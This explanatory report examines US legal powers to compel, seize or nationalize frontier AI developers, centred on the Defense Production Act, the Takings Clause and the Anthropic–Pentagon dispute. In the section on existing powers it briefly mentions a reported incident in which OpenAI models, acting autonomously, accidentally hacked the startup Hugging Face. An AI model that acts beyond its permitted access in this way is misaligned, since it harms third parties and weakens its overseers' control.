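# Legal powers of states to compel, seize or nationalize AI developers before an international project

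## What taking over an AI developer would involve

An AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The leading ones in the United States are private companies or parts of private companies. Most states have laws, usually written for war or economic crisis, that let officials order a company to do something, use its property or take it. How far those laws apply to AI developers now matters in practice, partly because governments and labs have begun to quarrel openly, and partly because of proposals for a joint international project, an AI development body that several states would own or govern together. A state that joins such a project has to contribute something, but it does not own much of what it would want to contribute.

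One detailed proposal is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that ran an international satellite network. Nine countries would found it, with the United States holding 52% of the votes. Members would contribute money, services or products, and half of the computing power would be in the United States. They would also ban training runs outside the project above a threshold initially set at 10^27 arithmetic operations.

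The project would hire one or more labs, perhaps Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise attempt. The plan does not involve seizing any company. But a treaty of this kind binds governments, and the labs could turn the contract down. Governments that have promised to stop outside training or supply a model then need legal powers to stop the training or obtain the model.

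Taking over a developer is less of a problem for states that pool what they already own. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership of mid-sized economies that would combine computing power, talent and data, starting in part from public supercomputers such as Germany's Jupiter, which has 24,000 AI chips. They also warn against long reliance on rented computing power or foreign-owned hardware. The route is less clear for the United States, where the best models are privately owned. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the legal pathways to a US national AI project as an open research question.

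### The parts of a developer as legal property

An AI developer is made up of assets that have different owners and fall under different bodies of law, so no single legal title covers all of it.

The most valuable item is probably the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let anyone with enough computing power run it. Copyright protects software but probably not weights, because it requires a human author and, as Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, weights come out of a mathematical training process. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for most cases and cites scholars with similar doubts about Canadian and EU law. Patents probably don't protect weights either, since bare numerical values fall outside the categories of things that can be patented under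 US law, according to Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026).

The remaining protections for model weights are trade secret law and contract. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner takes reasonable care to hide. Unlike a copyright or patent, it loses protection once it becomes public. Any plan to share weights among several governments therefore risks the secrecy that makes them property.

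Copyright covers software that people write. It doesn't cover model architecture, training methods or content that an AI system produced alone, according to a guide by the law firm Sheppard Mullin on Mondaq. The more code a lab has its own models write, the more it has to rely on secrecy to protect its code as well. Patents can protect some AI inventions, if the applicant can define them specifically and they amount to more than an abstract idea. Musser argues that progress in AI comes mostly from data curation, spending on computing, management and know-how, which rarely meet those conditions.

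Chips and data centres are the easiest part of an AI developer to seize in the sense that they are ordinary physical property, but the developer often doesn't own them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other cloud providers own the data centres and chips on which Anthropic's models run. Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future cloud purchases, and to as much as $750 billion once chip leases are included. A state that took everything Anthropic owns would still have to deal with Amazon and the other providers before it could run the models at scale. A state taking over Google would not have this problem, because Google trains its own models and owns its own data centres.

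Researchers work for a lab under employment contracts and confidentiality agreements, but they are not property and can leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a pseudonymous former technical employee of a frontier lab, points out that researchers in California can move between labs at will because employers there lack non-compete agreements. jhallard also thinks much of a lab's most valuable knowledge is tacit, held unwritten in the habits and judgment of particular teams.

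Finally, a state could acquire the developer's shares. Owning most of a company normally means choosing its directors, but at AI developers voting power can be separate from economic ownership. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, describes the clearest case. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board through a special class of stock. A single share, which a company of the seven co-founders will hold, carries 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors get one vote per share, and the strategic business partners mostly hold stock with no vote. A state could therefore buy every share on the stock exchange and still not control the company. It would also need the trust's stock and the founders' share, and it isn't obvious what a fair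 price for these would be, since neither has any economic rights.

### Degrees of control

Nationalization strictly means the compulsory transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership, but people tend to use the word for all the steps below. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats formal seizure as the far end of a continuum, which seems right. The main steps are listed in order of how much passes to the state.

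| Degree of control | What the state can do | What the owners keep |
|---|---|---|
| Information demand | Make the company report on training runs, safety tests or security | The whole business |
| Priority order | Make the company fill the state's orders before others | Ownership, management and payment for the work |
| Ban | Forbid a sale, release, export or training run | Ownership, without the forbidden use |
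| Requisition of use | Use property, usually for a limited time | Title, and the right to have the property back |
| Seizure of assets | Take title to chips, buildings or weights | The company, with its other contracts and its debts |
| Seizure of shares | Vote the shares and, with enough of the right class, choose the board | Whatever shares the state leaves |
| Full nationalization | Own and run the entire company | At most a claim for compensation |

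The US government has already used or threatened the first three. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, required AI companies to report on training, adversarial test results and model weights. It relied on the information-gathering title of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law for directing industry for national defence. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the same act. The legal research institute LawAI judged that he probably meant Title I, the act's core power of compulsion, and called this an enormous escalation. On bans, The Cairo Review describes a temporary, government-directed restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5.

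The table ranks these powers by how much ownership the state takes, which doesn't track how much they harm the company. A ban on a lab's main product could ruin a business that would survive six months of requisition. A ban would let a government keep the promise in Forethought's treaty to stop outside training, but it wouldn't help it keep the promise to contribute, because a ban gives the state nothing to pool.

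Requisition is also harder to reverse when the property is information. An army can use a warehouse for a year and hand it back, but if officials copy a model's weights and return the disk, the owner has to trust that they deleted every copy.

A state that acquires a company's shares also takes on a company with debts, which in Anthropic's case include those hundreds of billions in computing commitments. If it takes only the assets, it avoids the debts but loses the contracts that supply the computing power. Seizing only some of the shares raises the voting problem again. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a US sovereign wealth fund that would receive half the share capital of the big AI companies. Half of Anthropic's ordinary voting stock would carry about a quarter of the general vote and no say over the directors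 whom the trust elects. A statute could give the fund special rights, but it would have to specify them.

### What decides whether a power holds up in court

Before taking over an AI developer, officials in the United States, as in most constitutional systems, would generally need a law that gives them the power to do so. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952 because no law authorized it. Legal authority can be in question even when a company agrees to a deal. When the Defense Department began to take equity stakes in companies, senators asked which law allowed it. Lawfare reports that the department had apparently relied sometimes on the Defense Production Act, which does not mention equity, and sometimes on other authorities.

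An old law with broad wording may not give a government enough authority to take over an AI developer. The most important recent example is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case about tariffs that President Trump imposed under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. That act lets a president who has declared an emergency "regulate" the importation of property in which foreigners have an interest. Six justices held that this power does not include the power to tax imports.

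Three of the six, led by Chief Justice Roberts, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic or political significance. Courts are most suspicious when officials discover a sweeping new power in a decades-old law. Roberts added that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, which would matter a great deal to a president who wanted to seize a lab in a crisis. But that part of the opinion isn't binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was sufficient, and three justices dissented. A lab that challenged a seizure could cite earlier majorities that applied the doctrine, for instance against the cancellation of student loans, but it could not assume that five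 justices would apply it to an emergency law. The government could answer that the tariff ruling was based on taxation and that a seizure is different.

Constitutional limits apply even where a statute is clear. In the United States, the most relevant is the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The same amendment guarantees due process, roughly notice and a fair chance to respond, and the First Amendment protects speech. Anthropic relied on both amendments when it sued over the Pentagon designating it a "supply chain risk". According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026), the company argued that officials had retaliated against its speech on AI safety, punished it for lobbying and given it no hearing. It also argued that the decision was arbitrary, a claim under administrative law.

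A court can issue an injunction to stop the government before or while it acts, or it can let the government proceed and award money later. Which remedy a company can get often depends on whether the law provides for compensation. Musser contrasts two cases about trade secrets. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court accepted a scheme that sent pesticide companies to arbitration over the value of their data. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas and did not provide for compensation. To get an injunction, a company also has to show a real threat. In March 2026, a federal court refused xAI an injunction against a California law on training-data disclosure because xAI hadn't shown that the general disclosures the law required endangered any trade secret. xAI has appealed.

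A developer that challenges a takeover in court may win too late. Lower courts held Trump's tariffs unlawful in 2025 but paused their own rulings, so the worldwide tariffs announced that April stayed in effect until the Supreme Court decided in February 2026. AI can advance a lot in ten months. A judge can order officials to return a data centre, but has no comparable remedy once several foreign governments have copied a model's weights.

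Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security, accepting an official's reasonable assessment of a danger instead of making their own. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design". CCIA, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain where they stand. A few weeks earlier, a federal judge in California had found a parallel action against Anthropic illegal because the Pentagon was punishing the company for its criticism. The two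 cases involved different rules, so they don't flatly contradict each other, but they suggest that deference helps the government most when the dispute is about the size of a danger, and much less when it is about officials' motives.

### Four tests of legal robustness

One could object that none of this matters much. The working assumption in jhallard's essay is that a sufficiently motivated government can rewrite the law. Perhaps so, but new laws need votes and time, and constitutional limits and the need for willing staff would remain. It is still worth knowing how far the existing powers go. A power is legally robust to the extent that it does well on four tests:

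1. Does a text grant the power?
2. Could a court block it before it takes effect?
3. What must the state pay?
4. Does the state end up with a working capability?

The first test must be applied to each demand separately. LawAI stresses that Title I allows an enormous range of possible demands and that the legal analysis differs for each, so the fact that a statute covers AI does little to show whether a particular demand is lawful. The second test concerns speed as much as final victory, as the tariff litigation shows. On the third test, compensation can range from a company's full market value to nothing. Musser notes that US courts have sometimes allowed the government to take property in an emergency without compensation.

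The fourth test isn't strictly legal, but it matters because a state can pool only assets that work. In its weak form, the test is whether the state can run the model that exists on the day of the takeover, which requires the weights, the supporting software and enough chips. In its strong form, the state must also be able to train the next model, which requires people who know how. The essay by jhallard imagines a government that compels access to one model, which falls behind the frontier within three months. Further pressure then drives out senior researchers and investors, until the state controls a lab that no longer leads. This is a thought experiment by someone with inside experience, and no government has yet tested it. The essay also concedes that the argument may weaken with time, because a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can resist in ways that a lab with 15 executives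 and largely automated research cannot.

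## The main views on whether states can and should take over AI developers

The debate about taking over AI developers involves a legal question, whether governments have the power, and a political one, whether they should use it. Nearly all of the debate concerns the United States. People who agree on one question often disagree about the other. For example, President Trump wants AI companies to grow fast and the journalist Spencer Ackerman wants to confiscate them, but both regard the Defense Production Act as a strong tool.

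### Existing powers are enough

On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote on Truth Social, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" The post came two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step framework for pacing AI development, which Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed, according to KSL's *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe*, a Reuters report. As evidence, Trump said his administration had already stopped AI people, including Amodei, from doing bad or potentially bad things. Phillips (2026), in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*, reported that the president was relying on the Defense Production Act and existing national security laws.

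Trump had a political reason to find current law sufficient, since a president who already has the power can tell Congress that it needn't act. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) treats the posts as an escalation of the administration's long-standing opposition to AI regulation. Trump was also talking about restraining companies, and a power to prosecute a lab or block a release doesn't make the government the lab's owner. A takeover could therefore be unlawful even if Trump is right about current law.

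A better argument for the same conclusion is that a determined government doesn't need an existing statute that would clearly hold up in court. It can change the law, as jhallard assumes, or use a doubtful law as a threat. Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that Hegseth, the defense secretary, didn't have to win in court if his ultimatum to the company was credible enough to change its behaviour. Other leading developers had reportedly already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work. The Cairo Review expects that if a leading lab refuses officials' demands, they will look for leverage in procurement, export controls and security classification, and won't necessarily wait for the market to resolve the dispute.

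This explains why companies make concessions, but it is less convincing about takeovers. A company gives in to a threat when giving in leaves it better off than fighting. If the government wants the whole company, the owners can protect little by cooperating and have a strong reason to sue. Anthropic sued over much less than a takeover.

It is also unclear how courts would react. Phillips reports experts' warnings that nobody has tested these Cold War-era tools on frontier models, and that the Defense Production Act was due to expire in December 2026. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* describes a bipartisan bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm". Its sponsors cited an incident in which OpenAI models, acting autonomously, accidentally hacked the startup Hugging Face. The bill doesn't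 prove that current law falls short, since legislators sometimes codify existing powers, but it suggests that some members of Congress want clear authority in place before an emergency.

### A takeover would need a new law

A second view is that existing law lets the US government direct a developer, and perhaps stop it, but not own it. The legal analysis behind this view comes mainly from the lawyers Alan Rozenshtein of the University of Minnesota; James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces; and Charlie Bullock of LawAI.

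Rozenshtein argues that the government has a strong case under the Defense Production Act when it demands priority for something a company already sells, and a weaker one the further its demands move from that. Baker thinks Congress should have said so clearly if it meant to make companies supply things they don't ordinarily make. Bullock is more cautious and told Rozenshtein that neither side's argument in the Anthropic dispute was "a slam dunk".

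These arguments are about compulsion, and Rozenshtein's article doesn't discuss seizure. But if it is doubtful that the act lets officials demand a new product from a company, it is more doubtful that it lets them seize the company.

The history of the act supports this. Its original Title II, which Schadlow describes in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, allowed the president to requisition private property when he considered its use necessary for national defence. Congress had granted this power separately from the power to direct industry, and let it expire in 1953. A government lawyer could reply that Title I still allows the president to allocate "facilities" as well as materials and services, though allocating a data centre's capacity is quite different from owning the data centre.

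The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang* relays a report that defence officials considered using an emergency law to restore Jensen Huang to the chipmaker Nvidia. The law doesn't let a president change a private company's personnel, but an official told the *Washington Post* that the government could use it to make Nvidia shift production. That would give the state considerable power over Nvidia but wouldn't amount to a takeover, because the state still couldn't choose who runs the company.

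LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* reached a similar conclusion about regulation while President Biden's reporting order was still in force. It considers whether the executive could license the development and spread of frontier models, and the hardware for them, without new legislation. It surveys a deliberately long list of laws, from export controls to the Atomic Energy Act, and its short answer is no. One reason is that presidents don't typically create regulatory regimes of that size without Congress, and in most cases shouldn't.

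This has proved a poor prediction. In 2026 the Trump administration built, without a new statute, a system that its critics call de facto licensing. The legal judgment may still be right, because an executive can act for some time without proper authority. But anyone who says a measure needs a new law should distinguish what a court would eventually decide from what officials will try in the meantime.

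People who hold this view don't necessarily want a weaker state. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a report for the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Baker calls it an overstatement to say that AI is ungovernable and urges policymakers to learn what existing laws can and can't do. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the rules for military AI. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Development Act, would replace voluntary government access to models with mandatory review by the National Security Agency (NSA), backed by penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This would give the government much more control without transferring ownership. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn goes further and refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence. The Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning.

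### States will prefer control without ownership

A third group thinks the question of seizure matters less, because governments can get most of what they want without it. This idea, usually called "soft nationalization", took shape among people working on AI safety in 2024. They were responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), which predicted that the US government would bring frontier AI research into a single state project modelled on the Manhattan Project.

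The reply was that the government would increase its control one measure at a time as its national security worries grew, and would take ownership only as a last resort. Its proponents argued that American policymakers tend to believe private competition is why the country leads in AI, so they would hesitate to end it. They also argued that the frontier labs' close ties to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each make a takeover expensive and difficult, and that lesser measures would usually be enough. The 2024 list of such measures has thirteen groups, including reporting duties, permanent government liaisons inside labs, licences for large training runs, and government-appointed directors, with the 2008 rescue of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac as a precedent.

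In 2025 events went against the forecast. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, writes that soon after taking office that January, Trump ordered officials to end Biden's measures on advanced models and left companies relatively free to act. Policy changed in June 2026 with an executive order on AI security and, four days later, a national security memorandum. Klare describes the new stance as more "custodial".

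The June order rejected licensing and set up a voluntary channel through which labs could give the government access to a model for 30 days before release. But the Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation around major launches. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, describes the arrangement as "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", in which the president decides which standards models must meet and when companies may release them.

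The forecast has so far been right that the state would gain a lot of control while the labs stayed private. It was wrong about how this would happen, because the government first pulled back and then abruptly stepped in. It also predicted that officials would choose among recognisable policy instruments, whereas The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, labs, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising a decision about Anthropic's Fable 5. National security, the expected motive, doesn't explain everything. When Trump raised the idea of government stakes in AI companies in June, he talked about sharing their wealth with the public.

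The forecast was also rather easy to satisfy. If reporting rules and ordinary government contracts count as soft nationalization, almost any active government will confirm it. A more demanding version would specify when control without ownership stops being enough. The Cairo Review attempts this. It expects Washington to move from seeing what labs do, to attaching conditions to training and release, to building labs into defence and intelligence work. Four kinds of event could push it towards that last stage or beyond, to outright seizure:

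- a model that crosses a widely recognised threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning
- a major training run or jump in ability that officials discover too late
- military dependence on frontier models
- a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough

The Cairo Review sees an early version of the first in Mythos, a model that Anthropic withheld from general release because of its hacking abilities. It also cites reports that the NSA was using Mythos to find weaknesses in Chinese networks, which is at least a start on the third. On this account, soft nationalization describes what governments do before a crisis and doesn't predict what they will do during one. The Cairo Review expects much the same sequence in China, with the state steering companies long before seizing them.

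Some writers both expect and want more control of this kind. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that the US government must treat the security of frontier labs as a national security responsibility and stop leaving it to the companies as a business decision.

Government control without ownership could hinder a joint international project as easily as help it. The Trump administration hasn't published its framework for model releases. Conner (2026) says in *The Many Open Questions* that this leaves open, among other questions, whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the government could obstruct a US lab that wanted to join a multinational project.

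### A takeover would be harmful or unlawful

The fullest argument that a takeover would do harm is the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in June. Its author, Adam Thierer, opposes both "hard" nationalization, or outright ownership, and a "soft" kind, by which he means equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships. (This is narrower than the 2024 use of the term, so two people can disagree about whether soft nationalization is under way without disagreeing about any facts.)

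Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approaches and business models will work, and that companies find out by competing in the market. Once the government co-owns AI systems, he argues, officials have to decide which companies deserve support and which technical solutions to develop, so political judgment replaces market competition. He expects this to lead to stagnation and endanger free speech. He prefers to address real problems through broad-based taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

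This is a good argument against taking stakes to share the wealth, because a tax can raise the money without putting officials in charge of research. It is much weaker against Forethought's project, whose supporters can agree that banning large training runs outside it would reduce competition and say that is the purpose. The disagreement is about whether the race between labs is a useful process of discovery or a danger, and general arguments for markets don't settle that.

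A related worry is the effect on companies the government has not targeted. Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute called the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic an overstep and warned that blacklisting one company would show many others what the government was willing to do to them. The threat relied mainly on the Defense Production Act. Huddleston's colleague Colin Grabow says in *The Defense Production Act* (2026) that administrations of both parties have turned this wartime mobilisation law into a general tool of economic intervention by stretching the definition of national defence.

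Democrats objected too. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026) quotes a statement by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim that using the act against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it. Their objection is practical as well as moral, because the act lapses unless Congress renews it, and a president who uses it too aggressively may lose the powers it grants.

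Other critics object mainly to the president acting alone. The Center for American Progress complains that Trump took control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order rests on broad executive discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Congress could address much of this criticism by passing a statute with proper safeguards, but Thierer's argument would still count against a lawful nationalization.

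### AI developers should belong to the public

Ackerman (2026) makes the most uncompromising case for public ownership in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, a column first published by the news outlet Zeteo on 30 October. Ackerman argues partly from the industry's own words, citing Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. People outside the labs can't tell whether the companies are really building something that could cause extinction or are exaggerating to raise their value before selling shares. Ackerman thinks neither possibility is a reason to leave the companies in charge.

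He also calls ownership of AI a question of sovereignty. He argues that the companies are becoming part of the national security state and are helping to write the rules that will bind them. He cites a draft bill from Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. He wants the American left to become comfortable with taking industries from their owners, and he thinks the owners should get nothing. Some readers had taken the column for a bailout proposal, and one pointed him to the huge sums France paid to industry when it nationalized companies in the 1980s. He replied that he meant confiscation through the Defense Production Act.

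Ackerman's plan is weakest on the law. The act no longer has a requisition title, and in most circumstances a seizure without payment would conflict with the Takings Clause, whatever statute the government used. The plan would probably need more than an ordinary new law.

Public ownership of Anthropic or OpenAI also poses a political difficulty, because the owner would be the administration that Warren accused of extorting companies, at least until an election replaced it. One could answer that the labs already work for that administration, and that voters can at least remove a government. But someone who favors public ownership and distrusts both the companies and the president still needs to explain why the president is the safer owner, or design an owner that the president doesn't control.

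Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed half stake is more modest, and some on the right also support public shareholding. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocks the Trump administration for its interest in equity stakes and treats OpenAI's reported offer of 5% as a payment to appease the president. A 5% stake would give the government income but very little control, so it is very different from what Ackerman wants.

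Few people, if any, seem to argue for national ownership as a deliberate first step toward pooling AI development in an international project. Ackerman and Sanders argue for it mainly on domestic grounds, while Forethought, which does want an international project, would contract with labs instead. National ownership could help such a project, since a government that owned a model's weights could contribute them without a company's permission. But a government that had just seized a lab in the name of sovereignty would have a strong motive to keep the model to itself.

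### Where the views part

Trump and Ackerman expect more from the Defense Production Act than Rozenshtein and Baker do, so much of the debate depends on whether the US government can use the act to make a developer work for the state. Those who predict control without ownership also assume that officials can stop a developer or shut it out of markets. If neither power amounts to a takeover, it matters whether a president can seize a lab without a new law, and whether the owners would get full market value or, as Ackerman wants, nothing. Secrecy law might let the state control research without buying anything. Thierer's fear of stagnation depends partly on whether a state that takes a developer's property also gets its know-how.

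All of these disputes are about American law. The United Kingdom and the member states of the European Union have different constitutions and far fewer frontier labs to take over, and in China the first question is how much control the state already has. Even a state that could lawfully take over a developer would still need the right to hand what it took to an international body, and proponents of the five views say little about that.

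## Can the US government order an AI developer to work for it?

The US government can probably order an AI developer to serve it before other customers if it wants a model the company already sells. It is much less clear that the government can order a company to change its terms, retrain a model or hand one over. Most of the argument is about the Defense Production Act of 1950, which successive administrations have used for purposes as different as expanding missile production and speeding up baby formula deliveries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

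### What the act still allows

The original act had seven titles. In 1953 Congress let the requisition title lapse, along with those on prices and wages, labour disputes, and consumer and property loans, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. Of the three surviving titles, Title I contains the main compulsory powers, Title III provides for loans, purchases and other financial help to companies, and Title VII covers information demands and agreements with industry, among other things. None authorizes the government to seize a data centre, a model or a company.

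The core of Title I is a single sentence, section 4511(a) in the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*. It gives the president three powers:

- Priorities: the president can require a company to perform contracts that the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence before its other contracts.
- Compelled acceptance: to assure that priority, the president can require any company that the president finds capable of performing such a contract to accept it.
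- Allocations: the president can allocate materials, services and facilities in whatever manner, on whatever conditions and to whatever extent the president considers necessary or appropriate for national defence.

The government can compel companies to accept orders "for the purpose of assuring such priority". On a narrow reading, this power only stops a company from refusing an order to avoid giving it priority, and doesn't let officials commission things the company has never made. Rozenshtein reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security read it more broadly, and think they can make companies accept contracts for products those companies don't ordinarily supply.

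The allocation power has the broadest wording but has been used least. The government used it in the Korean War to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production, and in the coronavirus pandemic to redirect medical supplies, but otherwise hardly at all. Congress added the word "services" in 1991, which helps the government with AI because access to a model over the internet is more naturally a service than a material or a facility.

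Section 4511 also has limits. Its priority power excludes contracts of employment, so the president can order a lab to perform a contract but can't order its researchers to stay. The president also can't control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market without finding that the material is scarce and essential to defence, and that defence needs would otherwise cause real hardship in that market. This second limit may not help a lab much, since it mentions only materials and Congress didn't extend it to services in 1991. But it took roughly its present form in 1953, the year Congress let the requisition title expire, so a court would have good reason not to read the allocation power as a power to requisition.

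The Commerce Department runs the system for industrial goods and services. An agency that wants priority puts a rating on its order, either DO or the higher DX, and names a delivery date. The company normally has 15 working days to accept or reject a DO order and 10 for a DX order, though in some emergencies it may have only hours. It can't charge more than it would for a comparable ordinary order, and it must pass the rating on to its suppliers. Anthropic's suppliers include the cloud companies that own the chips it uses, so a rated order could put Anthropic's computing needs ahead of their other customers'.

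A company can refuse some rated orders. Under section 700.13(c) of the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), three grounds for refusal matter most to an AI developer:

- The buyer won't meet the company's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the company doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.
- The company makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.

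All three exemptions apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the government that places an order can also remove them. They give a company an argument and some time, but lasting protection would have to come from the statute or the Constitution. The wording may also be different now, since eCFR's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* (2026), the government's online edition of the rules, records changes to this part of the regulations in July 2026.

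Title VII lets the president demand information from anyone when it is necessary or appropriate to enforce or administer the act. President Biden used this power in 2023 for the AI reporting rule in Executive Order 14110. Republicans called the rule overreach. Rozenshtein thinks the rule makes it harder for a lab to argue that the act doesn't cover AI at all, but requiring a lab to report on a training run is very different from requiring it to carry one out.

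According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the maximum fine for ignoring an information demand is $10,000, which is trivial for a leading lab. The act also requires officials to keep most of the information confidential, so a government would have to find a way around that rule to share a lab's training reports with partners in a joint project.

Refusing a Title I order is riskier because the act provides criminal penalties. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects a company that objects to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which judges can sometimes grant within days. A company that refused to comply would expose its executives to liability if a court rejected its untested reading of the statute.

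The act also allows voluntary agreements, in which companies coordinate with government approval. The Conference Board's *Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* notes that such coordination might otherwise violate antitrust and contract law. In March 2020, Trump delegated this power to the health and homeland security secretaries for the pandemic response. Rival labs could in principle use such an agreement to share safety research or divide scarce computing power. It would help a joint project whose labs wanted to take part, but it can't force a lab to join, and it would not protect anyone from European competition law.

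### The February 2026 threat

The government has come closest to using Title I on a frontier lab in its dispute with Anthropic. The company's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Then in January 2026, Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days.

Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until that Friday to agree. An Associated Press report, Courthouse News Service's *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), listed the possible consequences: Anthropic could lose its contract, the Pentagon could label it a supply chain risk, or the government could invoke the Defense Production Act to use its products more widely without its approval. By then, Anthropic was the only one of its peers still not supplying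 a new internal military network.

Anthropic didn't give in, and the Pentagon never carried out the threat to use the act, according to Axios' *Dems tee up legislative response to Pentagon AI fight* (2026). Instead, Trump told all federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's products over six months, and the Pentagon made the supply chain designation.

The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Rep. Sam Liccardo Forces Vote on Pentagon’s Misguided AI Posture* (2026) is inconsistent about whether the Pentagon invoked the act. It includes a speech in which Liccardo said the Pentagon had "invoked" the act and threatened to use Anthropic's software for six months without paying, but it also describes Hegseth as only threatening to invoke it. Free use would be an odd demand under the priority system, which lets a supplier charge its usual price.

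The government did not issue an order, so no court had to decide how Title I applies to AI. Rozenshtein points out that an order would have required officials to argue both that Anthropic's technology was so essential that they had to compel access to it and that the company was a supply chain risk. A judge might still have deferred to them on whether the technology was essential, but the contradiction would have helped Anthropic argue that the government's real aim was punishment.

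### Three demands for the same model

The dispute makes a good test case, since the government could have asked for Claude in at least three ways.

#### Priority access

If the Pentagon wanted guaranteed capacity on Claude during a war, on the terms other customers get, the government would have a simple argument for using a priority order. Anthropic already sells this service, and agencies regularly use such orders in defence procurement, including for software and IT services.

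Anthropic would have little basis for objecting. If it couldn't deliver by the date in the order, section 700.13 would require it to offer the earliest date it could, and prior commitments to ordinary customers wouldn't be an excuse. It could, however, insist on its regularly established terms of sale, which include its usage restrictions. The government would very probably win, but it would only get faster delivery of the same product other customers get.

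#### The same model without contractual limits

The Pentagon might want the existing model, with the same weights, but without Anthropic's ban on using it for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. This was probably its real demand in February. The government would argue that only the contract terms would change, and that its power to allocate services "upon such conditions" as the president thinks necessary covers those terms. Anthropic would reply that the restrictions are part of the service and that it offers no customer a version without them, so the government is asking for something new.

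Under section 700.13, Anthropic could initially refuse a rated order because the buyer won't meet the company's usual terms, or because the company doesn't supply an unrestricted Claude. Its position would be weaker if it had given other customers looser terms, since a supplier can't impose different conditions on rated orders than on comparable ordinary ones. Commerce could also direct the company to accept the order anyway, and a court would then have to decide the dispute under the statute.

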